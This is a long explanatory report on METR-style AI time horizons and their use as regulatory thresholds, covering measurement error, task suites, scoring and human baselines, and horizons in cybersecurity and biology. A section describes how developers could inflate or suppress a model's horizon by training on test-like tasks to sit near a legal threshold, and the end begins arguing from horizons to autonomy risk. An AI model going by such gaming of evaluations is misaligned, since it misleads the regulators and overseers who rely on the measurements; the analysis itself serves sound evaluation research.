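The much longer tasks in the new suite raised the ceiling. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours, well above the 16 hours at which the old suite became unreliable.

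Adding longer tasks does not make the human completion times more accurate. Paying several specialists to spend a week or more on the same problem is expensive, and according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks have human times that were estimated rather than measured, as many of the old long tasks did. METR's experts could err in the same direction on such tasks, and adding more tasks would not reveal the error. METR's staff also have to judge some of the work in the new suite, such as designing an AI evaluation, so differences between judges become another source of error.

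It is also unclear how large a gain in ability a doubling represents at these lengths. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, an agent might go from a 40-hour to an 80-hour horizon with only a small gain in ability. Where difficulty rises steeply, even a large gain would lengthen the horizon only slightly. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting the estimated difficulty of each task against its human time whenever a suite grows, since a standard straight-line fit would not reveal flat or steep stretches.

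Changing the task suite can also move a model across a fixed threshold. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes on the original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. A three-hour threshold would have exempted it in December 2025 and covered it in January 2026, though OpenAI had not changed the model.

### Rankings and trends are firmer than levels

Rankings avoid many of these problems because every agent attempts the same tasks. If METR overestimates the length of a task, the error raises the estimated time horizon of every agent that solves it. Two models can therefore have widely overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better.

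Nguyen and Fithian found further reason to trust the ordering. Their method also gives each model a unitless ability score. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of which models are more able, even if some of the labels in hours are wrong.

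Estimates of the trend in time horizons are less certain than model rankings but much more certain than absolute horizon estimates. For models released since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 107 to 161 days. The upper bound was 1.5 times the lower bound, compared with 12 times for the horizon of Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human completion times also had very little effect on the doubling time.

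The trend still depends on what analysts choose to measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The people also fail more often on long tasks, so a model can overtake them while its success rate is well below 50%. Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, because nobody knows how the score relates to the underlying ability. If so, even a perfectly measured doubling time would not show how quickly models are becoming more capable.

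Forecasters can often tolerate errors in the level of the time horizon. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Moss likewise found that correcting the supposed tenfold error in 80% horizons would move predicted dates by no more than about a year. But a regulator has to decide about a particular model, and a year is a long time when new models come out a few months apart.

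A regulator could make the threshold relative, using models' ranking on the suite because it is more certain than their time horizons in hours. For example, a developer might have to run domain-specific tests on any model that scores higher on the suite than the best model already tested. This would have worked reasonably well even when METR could not give reliable estimates in hours. However, it would not establish where danger begins, and during fast progress it would require new tests for nearly every leading model.

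### Which end of the interval to act on

A fixed threshold needs a rule for cases where a model's uncertainty interval includes the threshold. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings (log₂ of 66/5.3). At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 13 months of progress.

Suppose that a threshold is set at 40 hours, that horizons grow at this pace and reached 12 hours in February 2026, and that the interval always has the same proportions. A regulator would act in November 2025 if the rule were to act when the upper end of the interval reached 40 hours, in August 2026 if the rule used the point estimate, and in late December 2026 if it used the lower end.

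The choice also affects developers' incentives to measure well. If the upper end of the interval counts, a developer has a reason to pay for more and better tasks, since a narrower interval can put its model below the threshold. The upper end for Opus 4.5 was 21 hours on the original suite and 12 hours on the revised one, so better measurement would have put it below a 16-hour threshold. If the lower end counts, a developer gains from a small or saturated suite, because a very uncertain estimate almost never has a high lower end. Using the point estimate creates neither incentive, but it treats a horizon that METR knows to within 10% the same as one that could be five times higher.

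Which rule is best depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the agent's true horizon is above the threshold, M the cost of missing such an agent, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better on average when

P × M > (1 − P) × F

or, rearranged, when P is greater than F/(F + M). The point estimate corresponds roughly to acting when P is 50%, which makes sense if both mistakes are equally costly. Acting on the upper end of a 95% interval means acting when P is only 2.5%, which is right if a miss is 39 times as costly as a false alarm. The lower end is right if a false alarm is 39 times as costly as a miss. That would be a strange position for a rule that only requires more testing, but it is easier to defend for one that bans a model.

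For Opus 4.6 and a 40-hour threshold, P is about 8%, if the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A regulator who thought a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm would require the tests whenever P was above 5%, and so would require them here. But if METR's correction for random errors in human time is right, which METR considers very uncertain, the horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes. With the same relative uncertainty, P falls to about 3% and the regulator would not require the tests.

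A rule could avoid later disputes by specifying the task suite, the curve to fit and how to treat human completion times. But a regulator who had done this in February 2026 would have written METR's regularization mistake into the rule.

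## How the choice and scoring of tasks change the result

A time horizon describes an agent's performance on a particular set of tasks, so a different set can produce a different horizon even when every measurement is exact. Two software problems that each take a person three hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Sometimes human effort does not predict AI success at all. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and found that a job's price did not correlate with how often the models succeeded. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs, and METR could not explain the result.

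### Messy tasks

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, but much of an engineer's or researcher's work is neither. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* scored METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes. Among tasks of the same human length, models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of how people use the measure, notes that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That figure may exaggerate the effect of messiness, since the messier tasks could also have been longer.

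Models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Messiness therefore seems to shorten horizons without much changing their doubling time. However, METR designed these experiments to detect only large differences in trend, and even the messiest task had a scoring program.

Under the simplified curve, a feature of the work that halves the odds of success at every length also halves the horizon.

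### Code that passes its tests

A scoring program usually checks whether code works, but the people who maintain software also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), a short news summary, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Their reasons were poor code quality and broken conventions.

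Rejections on that scale could have a drastic effect on a horizon. Suppose that maintainers reject a share r of the passing solutions at every task length. Under the simplified curve, the 50% horizon falls from h to

h(1 − 2r)

A 16-hour horizon falls to 8 hours if maintainers reject a quarter of the passing solutions, and to about 3 hours if they reject 40%. If they reject half, the agent has no 50% horizon, because maintainers would accept only half of its work even if it passed every test.

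The real effect of scoring by maintainer review would be smaller than the measured one. A very short task, such as picking a file from a list, leaves little room for bad style. Maintainers also send human work back for revision, so a fair comparison would put the human solutions through the same review and let the agent respond to comments. The importance of code quality also depends on the harm a threshold is meant to prevent. Readable code matters for a program that a company will use for years, but not for an attacker's program, which only has to work.

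Developers can turn any task that a program can grade into a reinforcement learning exercise, and they train their models on large numbers of these. METR concludes that an automatically graded test would have to be more realistic than the developers' exercises to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, which is hard to achieve. METR also mostly writes tasks that it thinks models might be able to do within one or two years, which could bias the suite against kinds of work that will remain out of reach for longer.

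### Contractors and experienced staff

Maintainers fixed issues in METR's software 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. They had the advantage of what METR calls context, which is knowledge that is not in the task description and that most outside experts lack. A maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package, know where to look in the code, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

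METR also gave these issues to AI agents. The agents' success rates were consistent with their horizons on the main suite when METR measured each issue by how long it took contractors. Using maintainers' times instead would have given the same agents much shorter horizons, though the gap may narrow on longer projects, where a contractor has time to learn the code.

The time horizon also depends on which outsiders are timed. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, which would shorten all the task lengths and therefore all the horizons.

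### Tasks that need judgement

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Either a model can clear the bar without being useful to METR's staff, or the two results cover different models.

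METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release. This was one of only five tasks in the evaluation, which METR carried out during ten business days of access. Another was a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition in AI research and development. METR was looking for evidence that the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

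Judgement tasks make a horizon hard to calculate because success depends on somebody's opinion of the result. The horizon also depends heavily on the share of such tasks in the suite. By the same formula used for rejected code, a 16-hour horizon becomes 8 hours if an agent always fails judgement tasks and they make up a quarter of the suite at every length. METR has no natural share to use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

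### Real work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

Companies can avoid some of these problems by recording how well agents do the work that staff give them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved complex inference coding, which is writing code to serve models to users. The odds of success differ by a factor of about eleven (79/21 compared with 25/75). If the two kinds of task are equally long, the simplified curve implies that their horizons also differ by a factor of about eleven, even though both kinds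 of work are part of AI research at one company.

The same curve allows a rough comparison with METR's results. If a typical task in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours, the agents' 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to about 2 hours 25 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of about 4.6 months, close to the 4.3 months that METR found for models released since 2023. But GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is roughly 17 times as long as the October figure.

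The two figures may be based on the hours of people with different levels of experience, so the 17-fold gap between them may not mean that agents are 17 times worse at real work than at tests. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, it was counting the hours of experienced staff. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a difference that could account for nearly all of the gap. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, in which case OpenAI's figures would understate the agents' progress.

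*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is larger and growing. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks, and because 80% horizons are particularly sensitive to the method of calculation. Still, if METR's ratio applies to this work, the difference between contractors and staff is too small to explain factors of 33 and 41 on its own.

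In February 2026, a senior researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate their own job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then built a larger collection of tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant context themselves, and Epoch judges the results by the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

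A month later, Epoch tested six models, including the successors of those two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The successors roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on tasks from Epoch's own work, Astra scored 65% again and Fable scored 82%. A regulator who relied on the index would have treated the two models as about equally capable.

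None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that does this may not notice that its work needs improving, so more time might not help.

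Epoch's scores are not success rates, so they don't convert directly into hours. They also come from one organisation, whose staff designed the tasks and graded the answers. But they are evidence that two models that perform equally well on benchmarks can differ in how well they do real work. METR's suite could miss that difference if its tasks resemble the benchmarks more than the work.

### Training for the test

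A developer could also lengthen its model's horizon by training on tasks like those in METR's suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that this would be easy and might already be happening by accident. During 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Most of the tasks are private, but the paper that introduced HCAST describes the topic of each. Most tasks of roughly this length were machine learning problems or capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Developers already train their models in both areas.

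With so few tasks, a handful of results can change the horizon a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model's failure on all six tasks between two and four hours lowered the estimate. Most of those six were hacking contests, and the post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking because the skill is dangerous. One reader added that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the whole suite and GPT-5 about 70%, although Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long.

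The post also suggested that METR's choice of curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied that other curves produced the same trend, and a reader who estimated each model's success rate without assuming any overall curve got a similar result with wider intervals. The post's author largely accepted this but still thought the overlap between METR's topics and the developers' priorities was a serious problem. One of the METR paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among its main limitations.

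Keeping tasks private is a good defence against memorisation, because a model cannot memorise answers that its developer has never seen. For most models, METR's estimates hardly change when it leaves out the public tasks. Keeping tasks private does much less to stop a developer from training on thousands of similar hacking contests. Such training gives a model real skill at hacking contests, but readers may wrongly infer from its longer time horizon that it has become equally good at other work.

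Other benchmarks broadly agree with METR's trend. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with estimates of human time, it again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January 2026 update, notes that progress on Epoch's index sped up at about the same time as progress on METR's chart. It is unlikely that 14 unusual tasks caused all of this. But developers train their models for coding and other work that programs can grade, so agreement among benchmarks is weaker evidence about work that programs cannot grade. Epoch's hand-graded tasks are a better check on that work, and the two leading models no longer tied on them.

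Developers now benefit from a long horizon because it is good publicity, but a legal threshold of 40 hours would give a developer reason to keep its model's horizon just below that. It could leave hacking contests and similar exercises out of the model's training, as Anthropic may have done for safety reasons, according to the post. The model would then be worse at hacking, but its shorter horizon would also make it look less capable of long research projects, even though it might be as good at those as before.

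### What a rule would have to specify

A law that specified only "a 50% time horizon of 40 hours" would leave most decisions about how to measure it to the evaluator. The table lists five choices that the law, or a standard it refers to, would have to settle.

| Choice | What the rule would have to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Suite | The tasks, their weights, who keeps them secret and who may replace them | GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on one version and 3 hours 34 minutes on the next |
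| Scaffold | The software and tools, and whether the developer may adapt them to its model | o3's horizon was 94 minutes in one testing system and 78 in another |
| Token budget | How much text the model may process per attempt, or how much money evaluators may spend | Spending that is normal for a developer could be far above a tester's limit |
| Scoring rule | Programs or human judges, the pass mark and how to treat cheating | Maintainers rejected half of the code that had passed its tests |
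| Human baseline | Contractors or experienced staff, and how to combine their times | Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers |

Even careful evaluators make some of these choices informally. METR had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks when it revised its suite in January 2026, and the revision shortened the doubling time for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the old rate and seventeenfold at the new one. Such a change is tolerable in research if the researcher explains it, but a company just above a legal threshold would have good reason to challenge it in court.

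If evaluators limit an agent's token budget to a few dollars, they may find a much shorter horizon than a well-funded user would get from the same model. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000. For a safety threshold, the budget should reflect what the people or organisations in the threat model could afford, and evaluators would have to adjust it as prices fall.

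The way human time is measured also changes the result. Using the ordinary average instead of METR's geometric mean would make the times about 25% longer. A model with a 35-hour horizon could then score almost 44 hours and cross a 40-hour threshold. A rule based on the time taken by employees who already know the projects in the suite would need a much lower threshold to cover the same models, and evaluators would have to find such employees.

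A regulator would have to choose between consistency and realism in scoring. Scoring by computer program gives every developer the same test at low cost, but it excludes the work where models are weakest. Human judges can assess that work, but they disagree with each other, so a regulator would need several judges per answer and a way to keep their standards the same from year to year. The regulator could set the threshold on automatically scored tasks and separately publish the results on tasks scored by people, so that a change in the judges cannot push a model over the threshold.

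Anyone setting a threshold of several months would also have to decide how much feedback the AI gets, because people usually do projects of that length with colleagues and get feedback from a manager along the way. As of January 2026, METR had no tasks in which the agent exchanged several messages with a person. It therefore could not say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with as much feedback as a human employee would get.

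## How time horizons differ between fields of work

METR's suite consists mostly of software-related work, while safety frameworks also set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Someone who wants one time horizon to stand for all of these fields could be relying on any of three claims:

- Horizons grow exponentially, and at a similar pace, in every field.
- Horizons are equally long in every field.
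- A model's horizon on software predicts its horizon in a dangerous field, even if the two are different lengths.

There is fairly good evidence that time horizons grow exponentially across fields, but not that they grow at the same rate, and their lengths clearly differ. A threshold depends mostly on the claim about prediction, which has the least evidence.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new testing. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people.

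In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's task suite was in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around two minutes, but were growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so computer use was about two years behind.

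Part of the gap may have come from poor tools. In OSWorld, a test of computer use from screenshots, more than 75% of sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place. Misplaced clicks may not explain the low scores on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying structure of the web page.

The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR treated an hour of driving without human intervention as success at an hour-long task. It suspects that Waymo is far ahead of Tesla, so the figure may not be typical of self-driving cars.

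Horizons can also be far longer than the ones METR measured. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives the example of AI quickly finding information in long texts that most people would need days to read. Chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

None of the benchmarks showed growth clearly slower than exponential. But people tend to build benchmarks for work that is easy to score, and perhaps for fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in the data.

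### Estimating a horizon from one score

METR's usual method requires each agent's result on each task, but many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. In those cases, METR assumed the curve was as steep as the average on its own suite (β of about 0.6). It then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

For example, suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks take a person 10 minutes and half take 40 minutes. Under the simplified curve, h/(h + t), an overall score of 50% implies a horizon of 20 minutes:

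20/(20 + 10) = 67% and 20/(20 + 40) = 33%, which average 50%

A score of 80% implies a horizon of 92 minutes and a score of 90% implies 217 minutes, though no task in the benchmark takes longer than 40 minutes. If success actually fell twice as steeply with task length as assumed, a score of 90% would imply only 84 minutes. Success on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, falls steeply with task length, so METR found that estimating the horizon from the overall score alone gave a result that was much too high for OpenAI's o4-mini.

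The shortcut works better when tasks vary widely in length. On METR's own task suite, it gave horizons within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%.

The human times were also often rough estimates. For LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, used the times similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For another benchmark, he attempted 28 mathematics problems and got 24 right. The times for a school mathematics contest were based on how long a contestant should spend on each question in a three-hour exam. These estimates are good enough to show a fiftyfold gap between fields, but a twofold gap could easily result from how the times were estimated.

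### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR measured this with β, the steepness with which a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and left a benchmark out of its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a β of 0.25, the 50% horizon would be 47 times as long as the 80% horizon.

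Video length was a weak predictor of how hard questions about videos were for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. Taken literally, this estimate would put Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, above a 16-hour threshold.

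One reason is that a person can skip through a video, so its length is a poor estimate of human time. But irrelevant footage doesn't fully explain the result. When METR tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the footage needed to answer them, success fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of that length, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that answering a question takes about the same number of steps whether the video is short or long.

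As models improve, the time a task takes people can also stop predicting how well models do on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that took experts longer, but the best models did barely worse on them. A benchmark that gives a meaningful time horizon for one generation of models can therefore fail to give one for the next.

Computer use is an intermediate case. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), two people timed each task to estimate how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76% were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks rated easy for people. Agents took more steps on longer tasks, as METR's approach would predict, but their success also depended on how much they had to see and click.

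### Text-based work across the economy

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence from outside software in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do. People with experience in each job estimated how long the tasks take and gave more than 60,000 ratings of the models' answers. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits.

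Mertens and colleagues found that success fell much more slowly with task length in their data than in METR's. For a tenfold increase in length, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in their analysis of METR's results. Starting from a 60% success rate, a fall of 0.27 is a loss of only 6.6 percentage points. In 11 of the 22 job groups, including law and healthcare, they could not distinguish the effect of length from zero.

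The curve for all 41 models together is so flat that its horizons are almost meaningless. The 80% horizon is about three seconds and the 50% horizon is about 100 hours. A regulator could put the same models far above or far below a 40-hour threshold, depending on which of these success rates it chose.

The doubling time is also misleading. Horizons in this study doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend, but each doubling raised the success rate on a given task by only about two percentage points. Under the simplified curve for METR's tasks, a doubling raises success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 67%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. The best models passed about 60% of 90-minute tasks in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

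The test format may explain some of the difference. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Tasks like these may leave out much of what makes a week-long project difficult, such as working with files and correcting earlier mistakes. Computer and mathematical jobs also had a flat curve, with a slope of 0.29, so flat curves are not limited to fields far from software.

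Mertens and colleagues checked two other explanations for the difference. METR's slope barely changed when they left out its shortest tasks. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the whole difference only if the estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5. They think a more important factor is that METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, while much ordinary work is open-ended.

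### Offensive cybersecurity

Among the dangerous fields, offensive cybersecurity has the most horizon studies. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of tasks, ranging from half-second terminal commands to a contest problem that took the winning team 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time.

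Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project himself, estimated most of the human times with help from AI. The only recorded times for the longer tasks came from the first team to solve each contest problem. These were often elite teams, probably much faster than METR's contractors, and Peters thinks this could explain a large part of the tenfold gap. Each model also had only one attempt at each task and could use its tools at most 25 times. Peters (2025) added in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that all the data on longer tasks came from hacking contests, which resemble only a small part of real attacks.

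Later studies used better data on how long tasks take people. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI's earlier doubling time comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

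| Study | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 6 minutes at 50% for the best models | About 5 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 later measured at 16 minutes at 80% | About 8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | About 3 hours at 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, May 2026 | Too long to measure well for the strongest models | 4.7 months, before the two newest models |

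The increase from six minutes to three hours is thirtyfold, but the models in the two studies came out less than a year apart. At a doubling time of five months, horizons should have grown about fourfold or fivefold in that time. Either progress was much faster than the trend, or a large part of the increase came from differences between the studies in tasks, human times and limits on the agents.

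Raising the token budget alone, from two million to ten million tokens per task, increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That increase equals ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling time. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens because with more, they succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon.

Even with the limit, the models were close to the longest time horizon AISI's task suite could measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Both models exceeded AISI's earlier trend, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. The tasks were also self-contained exercises. AISI tests longer attacks separately on simulated networks and does not use those results to calculate horizons.

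Models that score similarly near the maximum on cyber tests can still differ in capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models hardly showed this gap, but newer, harder ones did. Even a time horizon measured entirely on cyber tasks may therefore miss differences in the skill that matters most for a particular attack.

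### Biology

No study appears to have calculated a time horizon for biology or laboratory work. Some biology benchmarks involve long tasks, but they do not provide the human completion times that METR's method requires.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience to attempt three tasks that combined biology and programming. The biologists spent 175 hours in total, with a limit of five hours per task. They scored 20% to 33% on average, and every AI model tested did better than the median biologist.

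The 175 hours come to about five hours per attempt, so most of the biologists probably used nearly all the time they had. This makes it hard to know how long someone would need to finish the tasks. METR's method also relies on successful attempts, and there were few. All three tasks had the same time limit, while estimating a horizon requires tasks of many different lengths. The results still suggest that models can be better than experts at some biology work that takes people hours.

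*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could reproduce the data analysis in 20 published biology studies. The best, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the results closely enough to preserve their scientific meaning. The average attempt cost $43 and took 6.8 hours, which is the agent's running time and not a time horizon.

Some of what made the tasks difficult may have little to do with human time. Models scored 37% on average when a study had less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, but 10% when it had more than 100 gigabytes. Longer chains of analysis were not consistently harder. Models reproduced 30% of results that were one step from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those further away. Koch and colleagues gave the agents the methods to use, so the tasks did not test whether an agent could plan a study.

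A time horizon for biology would therefore require new measurements of how long tasks take people. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, concludes that extending METR's approach requires more benchmarks that report human time. Koch and colleagues cite one possible starting point, a set of 129 genomics and biomedical problems that its authors estimate would each take an expert 10 to 40 hours. These times are only estimates, and their range is too narrow to fit a good curve.

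*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper approach, which estimates task difficulty from models' successes and failures, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This could fill gaps in a field where researchers already have human times for some tasks. But the method assumes that difficulty for AI corresponds to human time, so it cannot be used to test whether that is true in biology.

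### How well the software horizon predicts other horizons

The growth in time horizons is the easiest result to generalize to other fields. Beyond the growth in METR's nine benchmarks and the cyber studies, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that the 50% horizon on 50 mathematical programming problems grew from about 5 minutes to 4.3 hours in less than a year, doubling about every 75 days. However, only three or four of the problems were longer than the best models' horizons.

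Fields with similar doubling times can still end up with very different horizons. If two fields start with the same horizon, and one doubles every four months and the other every six, the faster field will have a horizon four times as long after two years. If the slower field instead had Tesla's doubling time of 20 months, the faster field's horizon would be about 28 times as long.

A regulator could adjust a threshold for differences between fields if the ratio between their horizons were stable, but the evidence for a stable ratio is weak. In mid-2025, the best cyber horizon was about a tenth of the software horizon. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's cyber horizon was about a quarter of its software horizon (about 3 hours in Lyptus's study and 12 hours in METR's). The cyber studies used different tasks and human completion times, so it is impossible to say how much the underlying ratio changed.

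AISI's revisions show how much a forecast of the gap between cyber and software time horizons can change in a few months. According to AISI, METR's data imply that the software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, it would halve relative to the software horizon about every nine months. In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months, which would make the same halving take more than three years. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either estimate predicted.

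Some agreement between software and cyber horizons is expected, because METR's task suite contains many hacking contests. Biology would be a harder test of whether the software horizon predicts capability in a dangerous field, but there is no biology horizon to compare it with.

### A 16-hour software threshold

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its horizon in some field reaches 16 hours, but the regulator measures only software horizons and sets the threshold at 16 hours there. Suppose horizons in both fields double every four months. The table shows what happens if the horizon in the dangerous field is ten times longer or ten times shorter than in software.

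| Dangerous field | Its horizon when software reaches 16 hours | Software horizon when it reaches 16 hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times ahead | 160 hours | 1.6 hours | About 13 months too late |
| Ten times behind | 1.6 hours | 160 hours | About 13 months too early |

A tenfold gap produces a 13-month error because it equals about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) of four months each. METR found larger gaps, of 40 to 100 times, between computer use and other fields. With a fiftyfold gap, the error would be almost two years.

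A threshold that triggers too early does little harm if it requires only domain-specific tests, but if it restricts a model's release, it could cost a company more than a year of sales over a danger that does not yet exist. A threshold that triggers too late is worse in both cases, because developers could release several generations of dangerous models before anyone had to test them.

A regulator could allow for a dangerous field having time horizons ten times longer than software by lowering the software threshold to 1.6 hours. But GPT-5 had already passed that level in August 2025, so the rule would now cover every leading model and no longer help the regulator choose which ones to test. A higher threshold would be safe only if someone had measured horizons in the dangerous field and found that they were not much longer than in software.

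## Arguing from time horizon to autonomy risk

In 2025, METR used its time horizon measurements of two OpenAI models to argue that these models, and the ones OpenAI would build soon afterwards, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR only had to argue that the models would stay below a time horizon that was still safe, so it did not need to know the horizon at which a model becomes dangerous.

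### The GPT-5 evaluation

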